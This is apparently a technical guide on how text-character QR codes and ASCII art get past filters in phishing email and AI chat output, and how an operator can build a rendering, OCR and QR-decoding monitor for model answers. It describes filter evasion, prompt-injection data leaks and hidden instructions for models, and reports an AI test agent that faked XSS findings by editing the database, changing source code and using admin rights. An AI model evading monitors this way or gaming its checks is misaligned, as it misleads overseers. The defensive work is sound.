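```

A person sees a capital H, but the string contains only 11 blocks, four spaces and four line breaks. It does not include the code point for H, which is 72.

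Readers can see the letter because dark shapes that touch look like one shape. The top two blocks on the left touch on screen but are four positions apart in the text. In a picture 49 characters wide, they would be 50 positions apart. The text contains no words for a word list to match, and a classifier trained on sentences receives only a run of repeated symbols, similar to a progress bar or a row of dashes under a heading.

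Emoji work the same way and add colour. Players of the word game Wordle post their results as grids of coloured squares, so a filter can't treat every grid as an attack.

A drawing or a word spelled out in blocks may break an operator's rules, but the reader can see what it shows. People can't read a QR code, so they find out where it leads only by scanning it with a phone.

### How a QR code stores an address

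The Japanese company Denso Wave developed QR codes in 1994. Each one is a grid of dark and light squares. Nayuki's *Creating a QR Code step by step*, an interactive demonstration, shows how software builds one.

The software first turns the address into bits and splits them into groups of eight, called codewords. From these it calculates extra codewords that let a scanner repair damaged ones. It then draws the fixed parts. A scanner uses large square markers in three corners to find the code and work out which way up it is, and lines of alternating dark and light squares to help count rows and columns. All but the smallest codes also have at least one smaller marker inside the grid.

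The codewords fill the remaining space, one square per bit, along a zigzag path from the bottom right corner. The software then tries eight masks, which are patterns that balance dark and light squares, and keeps the one that leaves the fewest large patches and shapes resembling a corner marker. It records which mask it used beside the corner markers so that a scanner can undo it.

Whoever makes the code picks one of four levels of error correction. In theory, a scanner can still read the code when 7%, 15%, 25% or 30% of its area is damaged, according to *Deep learning for classification of noisy QR codes* (2023). The higher levels leave less room for the address.

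The standard defines 40 sizes, called versions. *An End-to-end Method for Producing Scanning-robust Stylized QR Codes* (2020) gives a rule for the width that simplifies, for version *v*, to

width = 17 + 4*v* squares.

A QR code's width in squares is 17 plus four times its version number, so version 1 is 21 squares wide and has 441 squares, while version 40 is 177 wide and has 31,329. The email security company Barracuda published a phishing email with a QR code made of block characters. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Generation of Malicious QR Codes Uncovered by Researchers* describes the code as a 49-by-49 grid, which makes it version 8, with 2,401 squares.

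At one character per square, that code takes up 49 lines and 2,401 characters, not counting line breaks. Few ordinary answers contain dozens of consecutive lines of equal length made from one or two symbols, so a text code's size helps a filter find it. Some block characters cover more than one square, which shortens the text, so a rule should detect a dense grid rather than a fixed number of characters.

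### Text codes in phishing emails

Criminals have already used such codes in email. Check Point's *The Evolution of QR Code Phishing* describes more than 600 messages that the company's researchers saw in late May 2024, and Security Boulevard's *A New Tactic in the Rapid Evolution of QR Code Scams* (2024) reported the finding in June. The codes were made of HTML and small blocks of text, with no image. One email asked the recipient to log in to an account again. The senders didn't need much skill, since some websites generate such codes automatically.

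Barracuda's *Novel phishing techniques to evade detection* gave two more examples in October 2024. One email was disguised as a shared file about pay and benefits, and its QR code led to a fake Microsoft login page. The other impersonated the courier DHL. Barracuda counted 32 different block characters, each of which an email can encode in three ways. A filter that lists forbidden characters would have to include all of these encodings, while a program that examines the displayed result only has to distinguish dark areas from light ones.

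The technique was still in use in 2026. The security company Kaspersky says in *A lost art finds its way into phishing emails* that it has seen more of these codes lately, including one in a fake DocuSign message that asked for a company login. In the 2000s, spammers used ASCII art to disguise words that mail filters would have caught. They later hid links inside images, and some have gone back to text now that filters read images.

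Nobody has published how common text codes are among QR phishing emails. The available totals cover QR phishing of all kinds, most of which probably uses ordinary images. ESET (2026), another security company, detected about 100,000 cases a month between December 2025 and May 2026, with a peak in April. QR codes appeared in around 11% of the phishing emails it detected. *QRNet* (Harb, Trad and Chehab, 2026) cites a much larger count from Microsoft, which rose from 7.6 million attacks in January 2026 to 18.7 million in March. Check Point's 600 messages are far fewer, but they come from an earlier year and a single company.

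### Why scanners found no image

Mail security products typically check links and images separately. A link scanner collects the addresses in a message and compares them with lists of dangerous sites. An image scanner opens pictures and attachments, decodes any QR codes and passes on the addresses it finds.

A message containing a QR code made of characters has no written address for a link scanner to check and no picture for an image scanner to open. The address exists only as a pattern of squares. Techzine explains that some tools therefore let the code through as plain text.

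The companies say that these codes evade OCR, which is slightly misleading. OCR reads letters, and a QR code has none, so even a perfect OCR program would need a separate QR decoder. The tools failed earlier, because they didn't turn the text into an image that a decoder could examine. Barracuda advises taking a screenshot of any email that might contain a text code and reading the code from that. Kaspersky says its products still block ASCII art, using technology it added during the spam wave of the 2000s, but it gives no detection rate.

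### Can a model draw a code by itself?

Criminals who email QR codes made of characters use a generator to create them. A chat model might instead write the code's squares directly, as it writes any other text. Researchers have tested models on pictures simpler than QR codes.

*LTD-Bench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, tested how well seven models could draw characters as small grids of ones and zeros, such as a K in five rows of four. The best model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 85% on 50 such tasks, based on the average of scores from human graders and a grading model. People can do this almost perfectly. The K's grid has only 20 squares, fewer than a single row of the smallest QR code.

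ASCIIBench tested how well models produce drawings as well as how well they recognise them. Luo and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for five pictures of each of 752 subjects, then used CLIP, a model that compares images, to check whether pictures of the same subject resembled each other more than pictures of different subjects. CLIP scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.83 after the researchers removed inconsistent drawings. Luo and colleagues attribute the low score to the models' drawings in one passage and to CLIP in another, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The result is weak evidence about drawing ability, and the models were already old at the time.

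Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Unlocking the Latent Canvas*. They set 200 drawing tasks, such as a duck on water with waves below it, and had Gemini 3 Pro grade each result from both the text and a rendered image. The grade combined five criteria, and following the instructions counted most, at 35%. Gemini's grades correlated fairly well with those of human graders (0.85). On new subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.722 out of 1 and GPT-5.2 0.650.

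The researchers also trained a small open model on about 7,000 drawings. Training took roughly two hours on eight graphics processors. The model's score on new subjects rose from 0.342 to 0.703, close to Claude's. It scored 0.929 on subjects from its training data, so part of its skill came from memorization. Even so, anyone with modest equipment can greatly improve a small model's drawing.

Drawing is difficult because each part has to fit with all the others. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* gives this as the reason its models interpreted diagrams much better than they drew them. A model can recognise a cat from its ears, but to draw one it has to place the ears, eyes and whiskers correctly.

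None of these experiments asked for a QR code, and no published test appears to have done so. Testing has since moved on to pixel art, with *PixelBench* (2026). A QR code is harder in one respect, because a crooked cat is still a cat, while a code with too many wrong squares doesn't scan at all. The error correction levels give a rough idea of how many wrong squares a code can have. A codeword has eight squares, and one wrong square spoils the whole codeword. If a model gets a fraction *p* of the squares wrong at random, the share of damaged codewords is about

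1 − (1 − *p*)⁸.

At the highest error-correction level, a scanner can repair a QR code with about 30% of its codewords (groups of eight squares) damaged. If the errors are scattered randomly, about 4.4% of the squares can be wrong, or one in 23. At the lowest level, the limit is about 0.9%, or one in 110. Clustered errors damage fewer codewords, but errors in the corner markers may stop the scanner from finding the code.

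The model would also have to calculate the extra codewords and apply the mask correctly before drawing anything. A model can carry out these exact procedures step by step if it reasons for long enough, so the latest models may well manage them.

### Running a program instead

A model that can run code doesn't need to draw well to make a QR code. Free software libraries calculate where the squares go and produce a correct QR code from any address, as an image or as text. A model with access to one needs only a few lines of code.

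*Can ChatGPT generate QR codes*, a help page from Linkbreakers, which sells QR codes, recommends this method. It warns that ChatGPT's image tool produces something that looks like a QR code but may not scan or may open the wrong page. The company has a commercial interest in this warning, but the warning is sound, because an image tool imitates the look of a code, while a QR library follows the QR standard.

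Writing code helps a model only if the code does the difficult part. At a harder level of *LTD-Bench*, models wrote Python programs that drew letters from curves. GPT-4.1-mini scored 71%, lower than its score with grids, because it still had to work out each shape itself.

After running a QR library, the model may have to copy the result into its answer, and it can make mistakes when copying thousands of nearly identical characters. Some chat programs avoid this by showing the library's output directly, so the operator has to check that output as well as the model's own words. The model may also find a finished QR code in its source material. If a librarian asks a mail assistant to quote in full a suspicious email that contains a QR code, the assistant may reproduce the code.

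A test of a model's drawing ability is therefore a poor measure of the risk from a complete product. An operator needs to know whether the assistant can run programs and whether it repeats text from outside sources.

### No known case in a chat window

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a chat answer whose text formed a harmful, working QR code. Criminals have emailed QR codes made of text characters, and Permiso's ChatGPhish demonstration placed a QR code in a ChatGPT answer, but as an image.

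One likely reason is that attackers have had easier options. Someone who can control a model's answer can usually make it show a link, which the reader only has to click. A text code becomes more attractive once an operator has restricted links and remote images, because it gets past both restrictions. An operator should deal with links and remote images first, then add a check for text codes.

Whether a QR code made of characters will scan depends on the surface that displays it. Chat windows usually display code samples in a fixed-width font, but wide gaps between lines may distort the picture, and a narrow phone screen may wrap each row. The operator can test each surface by displaying a harmless text QR code for its own website and trying to scan it with a few phones. A surface where no phone can read the QR code still needs a check if people can copy the text elsewhere.

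### From grid to address

The check has four steps, and only the first has to run on every answer.

1. **Spot the grid.** A text filter looks for a run of lines with similar lengths, made mostly of block characters, emoji or a few repeated symbols. A row count that fits the formula, such as 21, 25 or 29, adds to the suspicion, but margins and characters that cover several squares can change the count. The filter should therefore not require an exact match.
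2. **Render it.** The program turns the text into an image, as the reader's surface would display it.
3. **Decode it.** A QR decoder reads the image. A language model is a poor substitute, since ordinary software already decodes exactly.
4. **Judge the address.** The operator applies the same rules as for any other link, without visiting the address.

If the chat window displays the answer as the model writes it, the program should hold back a suspected grid until it has checked all of it. The delay causes little trouble for the reader, because half a QR code is useless. The program also has time to act, because scanners normally look for all three corner markers and one of them is in the last seven rows.

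A program should be cautious with a grid that looks like a QR code but doesn't decode, because a phone might still read it despite gaps or colours that made the decoder fail. The program can try a second decoder and, if that fails too, replace the picture with a short notice. Some codes hold a contact card, network settings or a payment request instead of a web address, and the operator's rules have to cover these too.

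When the address passes the operator's check, the chat program can show it as an ordinary link, with or without the picture. Check Point recommends something similar for email, where a security product can replace a code with a safe, rewritten link. Harb and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kowalewski and colleagues in which only 13% of people recognised fraudulent payment requests in QR codes, compared with 46% when the same information was readable. More than half still missed the fraud in readable form, so showing the address doesn't replace the operator's own check.

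### Decoding a code or judging its looks

Some researchers have tried to train a neural network to recognise malicious QR codes by their appearance, without decoding them. Two experiments from 2026 used the same collection of about a million codes, so the approaches can be compared.

Nejati, Rabbani and colleagues built the collection in *CIC-Trap4Phish* (2026) from around 430,000 harmless addresses and 575,000 malicious ones. They trained one network on the pictures and several small language models on the addresses. Harb and colleagues then designed QRNet specifically for QR pictures and tested it on 150,861 codes from the collection. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the harmless and malicious classes. F1 combines the share of malicious codes a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

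| System | What it examines | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, Nejati and colleagues | Picture | 0.883 |
| QRNet, Harb and colleagues | Picture | 0.904 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | Address | 0.961 |
| BERT-Tiny | Address | 0.986 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Address | 0.992 |
| ModernBERT | Address | 0.993 |

Every model given the address as text did better than both networks given the picture. BERT-Tiny, a text model, also took only about 28 minutes to train, while the first image network took 17 hours. QRNet's overall accuracy was 90.5%. Its published figures imply that it missed about 10% of the malicious codes and raised a false alarm on about 9% of the harmless ones, so the library's members would soon complain if it were used to block codes.

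Harb and colleagues say QRNet has an advantage because it doesn't need to decode the code. Their own data suggest that this saves very little, since an ordinary decoder read 29,989 of the 30,000 test images they ran it on. QRNet might help with the few that a decoder can't read, but it also does poorly on damaged images, and classified every heavily blurred code as malicious.

Classifying QR codes by appearance works even though Nejati and colleagues found harmless and malicious codes almost indistinguishable by several measures of similarity. A QR code encodes the whole address, and a longer address needs a larger code. In this collection, the most common image size differed between the two classes. QRNet can also identify a code's version with 99.5% accuracy, so it may be judging partly by the length of the address. That clue could reflect how the researchers gathered their examples more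 than anything that makes an address dangerous.

QRNet was right 92.4% of the time on a second collection of 200,000 codes, without further training. So the patterns it learned aren't peculiar to one dataset, although both datasets consist of clean, computer-generated images. Neither experiment included codes made of characters, which have gaps and uneven squares.

The scores for reading addresses may be too high for the same reason. Malicious addresses in the collection contained more digits and symbols, but a criminal can register a short, plain name. An operator with a list of approved sites doesn't need to guess from spelling. The library accepts only codes that lead to its own catalogue, and it has to decode each code to check.

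### Sign-in codes and other legitimate uses

Kaspersky argues that the only possible purpose of a text-based QR code in an email is to get past security controls. That is a reasonable rule for email, where a legitimate sender can attach an image instead. Kaspersky accepts that ordinary QR codes have legitimate uses in email, such as sending a map location or an app link to a phone.

The rule doesn't work in a terminal. Many terminals can't show images, so command-line programs print QR codes as blocks of text, often to let a user sign in or link an account by phone. If the library's technician signs in this way, a filter that removes every character grid would stop her. Programmers also use character grids for diagrams, and people ask assistants for ASCII art for fun. A filter that sends grids to a decoder leaves the diagrams and art alone unless they contain a code.

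The last step of the check can miss malicious sign-in codes. Nejati and colleagues describe an attack called QRLJacking, in which a criminal shows the victim a sign-in code from a real service. Scanning it approves the criminal's session and gives the criminal access to the victim's account. The address in the code can belong to the real service, so checking it against a list of approved sites would not catch the attack.

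The operator can close this gap by checking where the code came from. If the technician's program prints a sign-in code that it has just requested itself, the check can exempt that one message. It should not exempt a sign-in code inside a model's answer, even if the address is genuine. If members want QR codes for their own web pages, the library can offer a separate tool that encodes only the address the member typed and prints that address underneath.

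## Inspecting the rendered result

The check for QR codes made of characters converts a suspicious grid into an image before the reader sees it. An operator can render whole answers in the same way and look for text that is invisible on screen, links that hide their destinations, and pictures that a word list can't detect.

Email security companies already do part of this. Microsoft says Defender for Office 365 can take a picture of a message, extract the visible text with OCR and analyse that text. An invisible character in the middle of "funding" doesn't show in the picture, so the OCR program reads the whole word. Microsoft hasn't published how many messages this layer catches that the others miss. Sublime Security has a public detection rule that takes a screenshot of a message and scans it for QR codes. Another of its rules renders an attached web page, decodes any QR code in the screenshot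 and analyses the link. OPSWAT's *ASCII-based QR code* describes a document scanner that finds QR codes made of text characters in Office files and reports their links, but doesn't remove the codes.

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a complete monitor of this kind for its own models' answers, although some may run one privately. The nearest published design, *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), checks documents for hidden instructions to a model. An operator has to assemble the rest from existing parts, and nobody has published a test of how well those parts work together.

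### The steps, in order

Suppose the library's assistant describes a new exhibition in two paragraphs, with a link, a poster image and a decorative banner made of block characters. The monitor would handle the answer like this:

1. Normalise the text, with exceptions for legitimate uses such as flag emoji. This exposes hidden instructions and words that someone has split with invisible characters.
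2. Parse it with the chat window's own parser, in the same version and with the same settings. This finds markup that a different parser would overlook, as happened in EchoLeak.
3. List every link, image, form, frame and script with its address, and apply the operator's rules to each. This step deals with data leaks, scripts and misleading link labels. The poster passes only if its address does.
4. Lay out what remains with the reader's fonts, window width and colours. The banner's characters now have positions, and so does any text that is too small to read or lies outside the window.
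5. Rasterise the page in an isolated browser with no network access, which shows whether the text stands out from its background.
6. Examine the image with three programs. OCR reads the visible words, a QR decoder looks for codes, and an image classifier looks for drawings and large lettering.
7. Compare their results with what the text filter found. A large difference suggests that the answer shows the reader something other than what its text contains.
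8. Release the answer, alter it or hold it.

The monitor can often make an answer safe by altering it, such as by dropping the poster, printing a link's destination beside its label, or replacing a QR code with the address it contains. Removing something can shift the rest of the page, so the monitor should render the altered answer again if it still contains a picture made of text characters.

### Checking the version that the reader gets

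The word filter can keep its normalised copy, but the parser and the test browser need the exact text that the operator will release. If a monitor renders a cleaned copy and then releases the original, it has not checked how the released text will display.

When a sanitiser and a browser each parse the same text, they may interpret it differently. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* gives the example of DOMPurify, a widely used sanitiser that can return its cleaned HTML as a string, which the browser then has to parse again. The correct interpretation also depends on where the markup will go. A table cell makes sense inside a table but not in an ordinary block, and a sanitiser that receives only a string has to assume one or the other. The Sanitizer API, a newer browser feature, aims to avoid both problems by making the second parse unnecessary and the location explicit.

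One chat window can also contain two renderers. GitLab's *feat(DuoChat): Add default markdown renderer for streaming messages* describes how Duo's chat formatted an answer in the browser as it arrived, then replaced it with HTML from GitLab's server. While a code sample is still arriving, some parsers would mistake a comment in it for a heading. GitLab's browser parser avoided this by treating the end of the text received so far as the end of the sample. An operator with such a product has to run both renderers in the monitor or stop using one.

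### Isolating the monitor's browser

The monitor's browser opens untrusted material, so an attacker may target the monitor itself. The browser shouldn't hold any login credentials or have access to the operator's network. The monitor should use a fresh browser for each answer and discard that browser afterwards. It should also limit the browser's time and memory so that an enormous table can't delay other answers. If the browser crashes or runs out of time, the monitor should treat the answer as unchecked and withhold any parts that needed rendering.

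The monitor must render the output with network access off, because loading a remote image could leak data. Remote images therefore appear as empty boxes, and the monitor can't check their content. Interactive pages still need to run in a sandboxed frame, because the monitor takes a screenshot of only the first view.

The software is easy to find. Google Cloud's *Image Utilities* lists ready-made actions for turning content into an image in a Chromium browser and running OCR on an image. Murray's tool uses Playwright, which automates a browser, and the free OCR program Tesseract.

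### What the text says and what the picture shows

Murray built PhantomLint to find instructions that people hide in documents for a model to read. Job applicants, for example, have put them in CVs in white text on a white page. A filter that checks only the text can find such an instruction but can't detect whether it is visible, so it would also flag an article that discusses the practice.

PhantomLint first compares each block of text with ten typical phrases, using a small language model that measures similarity of meaning. If part of the block resembles one of them, the tool finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies, renders that area and runs OCR on the image. It then computes

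hidden = words in the text − words that OCR found in the image

and raises an alarm only if the hidden words overlap the suspicious ones. An OCR mistake in an innocent sentence therefore has no effect. The small area is important, because the same words might be visible elsewhere on the page.

The test works without knowing how the author hid the text. Murray made 26 documents that hid prompts using nine methods, including a font that draws every letter as a blank, and the tool found the prompt in all of them. On a collection of 3,402 documents, the false alarm rate was about 0.092%. The first test was small and run by the tool's own developer. The larger collection includes all the papers from a machine-learning conference, which are neatly typeset, and chat answers full of emoji, code and formulas would probably give OCR more trouble.

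A monitor for model output would need two changes. It should compare the picture with the text that the parser identifies as visible, because chat programs hide some text for good reasons, such as the address behind a link or the description of an image that loaded correctly, and a formula looks quite different on screen from its source. It should also leave hidden addresses to the rules for links.

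The other change is to compare in both directions. PhantomLint looks for words that are missing from the picture, whereas a character picture shows something that is missing from the text. The monitor has to compute this as well:

added = what the image programs find − what the text contains

For the capital H built from blocks, the result would be the letter H. The monitor can pass the added words to the ordinary text filter, so that the filter treats a forbidden word drawn in blocks the same as a typed one.

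Software can also detect things a person would miss. Tesseract could read almost-white letters on a white background, so Murray blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. The QR decoder should get the unblurred image, because a phone camera may pick up a faint code that its owner hasn't noticed.

### How large a picture to show the classifier

OCR programs are designed to read ordinary letters and may not recognise a letter made of other characters. Models that accept images are an alternative, but *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (Hua and West, June 2026) found that their success depends on the size of the picture.

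The researchers took 20 offensive words in English and 20 in Chinese, drew each as a picture made of characters in eight styles, and rendered the pictures at ten sizes, from full size down to a tenth. They then tested eight models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mistral Small 3.2, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-VL 30B and Nemotron Nano 12B. They asked each model whether the image's emotional tone was positive, negative or neutral, and counted "negative" as a detection. They reasoned that the individual characters were harmless, so a model would answer "negative" only if it recognized the overall shape.

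The models missed most of the pictures, with average detection rates between 6% and 45% across the eight styles. Language made little difference to detection. The researchers could test for a trend in 62 combinations of model and style. As the picture grew, detection fell significantly in 37 of them and rose significantly in none. In a large picture, a model can read the individual characters and may attend to those, but in a small one they blur together and the shape stands out. The size at which detection failed varied between models, and some did badly at every size.

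These percentages are a poor guide to how a real monitor would do. The test asked about mood rather than harm, and in one published example Gemini was marked wrong for calling the image neutral, even though it had read the letters correctly. The test also had no harmless pictures, so a model that always answered "negative" would have scored perfectly. Several of the models were small and cheap, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The effect of size is more convincing, because each model saw the same words with the same question at every size. Hua and West also cite an earlier finding by Jia and colleagues that lower resolution helps models recognise ASCII art.

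A monitor should render the answer at the size the reader sees and show the classifier that image along with several smaller copies. The right sizes depend on the model, so an operator has to find them by testing its own model, and test again when it changes models. The QR decoder still needs the full-size image, because shrinking can merge a code's squares.

### On the server or on the reader's device

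A monitor on the operator's server can use a large classifier to check an answer before the reader receives it. But it can only estimate how the answer will look on the reader's display. The library knows which fonts its web page requests, but not whether a member has enlarged the text or replaced the fonts with her own.

Software on the reader's device can inspect the actual layout using the browser's own parser, and the rendered image of the conversation never has to leave the device. However, a good classifier may be too demanding for a phone, and the operator must build the monitor into every client. OpenAI's first image check was missing from its phone apps for that reason. A check on the device also can't stop a user who wants the forbidden content, because the text has already reached a machine she controls.

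For most operators, it makes sense to split the checks between the client and the server. The client applies the rules for links and images as it parses the output, since parsing determines exactly what will be displayed. The server handles word filters, OCR and pictures.

The server then has to choose which screens to imitate. A narrow window can destroy a picture made of text by wrapping its lines, or bring together shapes that a wide window keeps apart. Dark mode swaps light and dark. Even two window widths, two colour themes and three image sizes for the classifier produce twelve images for one answer.

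It takes less work to restrict how the display can lay out text. If the chat window always shows character grids in one fixed-width font that the operator supplies, with a scroll bar instead of wrapped lines, nearly every reader sees the same layout. The operator could also send the image that the monitor checked instead of the text. This guarantees that readers see what the monitor checked, but they couldn't copy the words, and a blind member's screen reader couldn't read them. That might be acceptable for a banner but not for a whole answer. Neither measure helps once a reader pastes the text into another program.

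### Which answers to render

Normalising and parsing are quick enough to run on every answer. Rendering and classifying take more time and computing power, and they add almost nothing for an answer of two plain paragraphs.

Rendering only the answers that a cheap test selects saves a lot, but the monitor can't catch anything that the test misses. If the test selects a fraction *s* of the harmful answers, and the full inspection recognises a fraction *d* of those, the system catches

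*s* × *d*

of the total. With *s* at 0.80 and *d* at 0.95, it catches 76%. A better classifier can raise that to 80% at most, whereas a more generous selection could raise it further. The cheap test should therefore send along anything with a dense grid, unusual characters or markup that the parser had to repair, even if most of it turns out to be harmless. A false selection costs some computing time and perhaps a short delay, but the reader still gets her answer.

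For some display surfaces, it is worth rendering every output. An assistant that sends only a dozen newsletters a week can inspect each one, and a mistake in any of them would reach every member at once.

### Content that changes after the check

The monitor's verdict applies only to what the server sent at the time of inspection, and the server can later replace a harmless poster with a QR code. For images, the operator can keep such a change from reaching readers by using a proxy that fetches the file once, stores it, has the monitor inspect the stored copy and gives readers only that copy. The proxy should still accept only signed addresses.

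The page behind a link can change after the answer appears, so a check at that point may not reflect what the page will contain when someone clicks. Mail and messaging products therefore check again at the time of the click, and Microsoft has extended this scanning to links in Teams conversations. For QR codes in email, Microsoft extracts the address while the message is in transit, opens some of the pages in an isolated environment and saves screenshots of them. Scanning a code from the screen with a phone normally bypasses any time-of-click check, which is another reason to replace the code with a link.

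The renderer can change after an answer has been checked. When a member reopens an old conversation, the chat program may display it with a newer version of its Markdown or diagram library, which may act on text that the old version ignored. An operator who stores verdicts should record the renderer's version with them and check old answers again after an update.

### When the answer is still arriving

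A mail program can hold a message for a few seconds without anyone noticing, but a chat window usually shows the answer while the model is still writing it.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied Baidu's chat service, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 politically sensitive questions, five times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They compared the data that reached the browser with what the page displayed.

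All five services sometimes blocked an answer after sending part or all of it. Interrupted answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were, on average, about as long as complete ones. On some services, the text was briefly visible before an error message replaced it. Baidu's service sent the whole answer and hid most of it in the browser, so anyone who inspected the traffic could read all of it. When a service blocked an answer after a web search but before the model wrote anything, the browser had already received the links from the search.

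These filters looked for political content, and the services have changed since. But any late check would likewise run after the output had begun to appear, and the consequences can be worse for rendered output. A reader who glimpses half a sentence may forget it, but an image request takes effect immediately, and deleting the image doesn't undo the request. SearchLeak worked in this interval between rendering and checking.

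Operators can often choose the order themselves. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains the choice in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. By default, Bedrock holds each piece of the answer until its filters have scanned it. In the other mode, it sends each piece at once and scans in the background, then blocks the pieces that follow if it finds a problem. AWS warns that readers may see unsuitable content until the scan is complete, and the faster mode can't mask sensitive information at all. The exposure is easy to estimate:

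exposed text = writing speed × checking time

A model that writes 50 tokens a second, with a check that takes two seconds, exposes 100 tokens. An image address needs far fewer.

Scanning each piece before showing it isn't enough for markup, because the pieces are cut without regard to the answer's structure. The default interval between checks is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), so a long web address can span several intervals. Chrome for Developers' *How LLMs stream responses* says that a program can't format Markdown by parsing each piece separately. In Google's guidance for Chrome developers, Nalpas (2026) recommends sanitising the whole answer so far at every update, because malicious code could be split between two pieces. Nalpas also recommends building the page off screen before showing it.

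Building the rendered result off screen can still trigger image requests, because a browser can request an image as soon as the page creates it, even if the page never displays it. The sample code from Nalpas permits images and doesn't restrict their addresses, so an operator who copies it needs a separate rule for image addresses and has to apply that rule before the program creates the image.

A better method is to hold back each element until it is complete. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, does this in its Sidekick assistant. When a character could be the start of a Markdown link, the program holds the text back until the link is complete or another character shows that it isn't a link. Shopify did this to spare users half-finished punctuation, but the program can also change a link before passing it on, and a monitor could check the address at the same point. The link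 is delayed only while it is incomplete and would be unusable anyway.

Catching some harms requires holding back a whole block (a paragraph, list, table or code sample) until it has been checked. For example, a picture made of text characters is unrecognisable until most of its lines are there. At 50 tokens a second, an 80-token paragraph would appear after 1.6 seconds, plus the time for the check, and a long table would take several times that.

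Later text can change how a parser reads a block that is already complete. For example, one Markdown feature lets a closing mark further down turn the beginning of an answer into metadata. TanStack, which publishes a Markdown library, advises developers to turn this feature off for AI answers. Unless the operator disables such features, only the whole answer can safely be treated as final.

Another option is to show the answer as plain text first and format it after the check. Until then, links can't be clicked and images can't load. This works only if the display treats the text as plain. A terminal would still act on control codes, and a messaging app might turn a bare address into a link and fetch a preview. Plain text also doesn't protect against pictures made of text characters, which are visible without formatting.

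| Method | What the reader notices | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold whole blocks | Text arrives a paragraph or table at a time | Later text may change how the parser reads an earlier block |
| Show plain text first | Raw punctuation, then a formatted answer | Character pictures and forbidden words are visible before the check ends |
| Check afterwards | No delay, but text may disappear | Images may have loaded, and the reader may have read or copied the text |

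An operator can combine the first two methods. The library could show ordinary prose as plain text as soon as the word filter has passed it, hold each link or image until its address is complete, and hold a character grid until the monitor has rendered it. Most answers contain only prose and perhaps a link, so members would rarely notice a delay. Checking afterwards can still find answers that the other checks missed, but it cannot stop a request that the browser has already sent.

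Slack messages and emails don't have this problem, because the assistant can finish the whole answer and wait for the monitor before sending it.

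## Testing the checks and counting their errors

Before the library relies on its monitor, someone has to measure how often the monitor misses harmful answers and how often it flags harmless ones. A claim such as "detects 90% of attacks" covers only the misses, and the figure depends on which attacks the tester tried.

### Building a safe test set

Most of the test set should be ordinary answers, because they make up nearly all of the traffic. The library can take a random sample from its own logs after removing members' details. The sample needs thousands of answers, since a check that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 would probably flag none in a hundred.

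A random sample may contain few legitimate answers that look like attacks, so the tester has to add them deliberately. For the library, these would include:

- an HTML lesson whose sample script should appear as text
- a diagram drawn in characters, a progress bar and a Wordle score
- a Welsh flag emoji, which contains invisible characters
- a book-cover address with a long query
- the sign-in QR code that the technician's own program prints.

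False alarms on the look-alikes need a separate count. If look-alikes made up half of the test set, the overall false alarm rate would mostly reflect how many of them the tester had added.

For the harmful answers, the tester can start from published cases that vendors have already repaired, which can be found in Willison's running index of data leaks. Each case needs a harmless copy that still uses the feature under test. A test image loads only from the tester's own server, and its address contains a case number where an attacker would put private data. A test script changes one word on the page, and a test QR code opens a page that reads "This is a test". The test accounts belong to invented members with invented loans, so an unexpected leak would not reveal any real person's data.

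An address can also record where the tester used it:

```
https://canary.library.example/case-014-slack.png
```

If this address turns up in the server's log, the tester knows that case 14 caused a request in Slack.

The tester should pass these stored answers to the display software through a small program that stands in for the model. A real model might refuse to write the test image, so the tester wouldn't learn whether the chat window would have loaded it. The stand-in should also send answers in pieces, cut at different points, because Copilot's SearchLeak flaw existed only while an answer was arriving. Separate tests with the real model are still worthwhile because it may write something nobody thought to put in the test set.

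Whoever tunes the filter should not see all of the cases. Otherwise the filter may end up recognising those particular examples and little else.

### Watching the screen and the network

AppSec Labs, a security testing company, recommends separately testing each place where output appears, including chat bubbles, summary panels, notifications, exported documents and emails. The library already has an inventory of these places, so the tester can run every test case in each one. The tester also needs to reopen saved conversations and test them again.

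For each case, the tester keeps both a screenshot and the network log. The log is needed to detect a one-pixel image, which can send a request without changing anything a person would notice, and the screenshot is needed to detect a false security notice or a QR code made of characters, which can appear without sending any request.

An empty log can mean that the check worked or that logging failed. The tester should first display a harmless image with the checks turned off and confirm that the request for it appears in the log. Some requests arrive late, for example when a recipient opens an email the next morning. Others, such as the address lookups made by Apple's Terminal, never reach a web server, so the tester also needs the log of the server that answers them.

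### A script that appears but does not run

A tester checking for cross-site scripting (XSS) has to confirm that the script ran. Finding it in the page's HTML isn't enough, because the page may display it as text.

Checking whether a script runs in the browser can still produce false positives. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for XSS in web applications. In one experiment, they accepted any finding in which a script ran in the browser. The agent reported 111 flaws, but only 10 were real. In their preliminary study, an agent had produced such false findings by writing a script straight into the application's database, changing the application's source code, running the script directly in the test browser, or using administrator rights that no attacker would have.

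RECEIPT therefore repeats every reported attack in a fresh copy of the application. The attacker's part of the test can only send web requests, and the victim's part can only perform ordinary actions, such as clicking, in a real browser with a separate account. On 95 open-source applications, the researchers found no false positives, and the system confirmed 24 previously unknown flaws. But on the 45 applications with a known flaw, it found that flaw only 36% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence that an application is safe.

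Human testers can make the same mistakes, especially if they leave old test data in place or do everything as an administrator. The library should restore a clean copy before each test, then plant the script from an ordinary member's account and open the saved conversation from a librarian's.

### What garak covers

Free tools such as garak, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, can supply some of the test cases. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, version 0.18.0 can test anything from a bare model to a full application. It has more than 190 probes, which are sets of prompts designed to make a system fail, and detectors that examine the responses.

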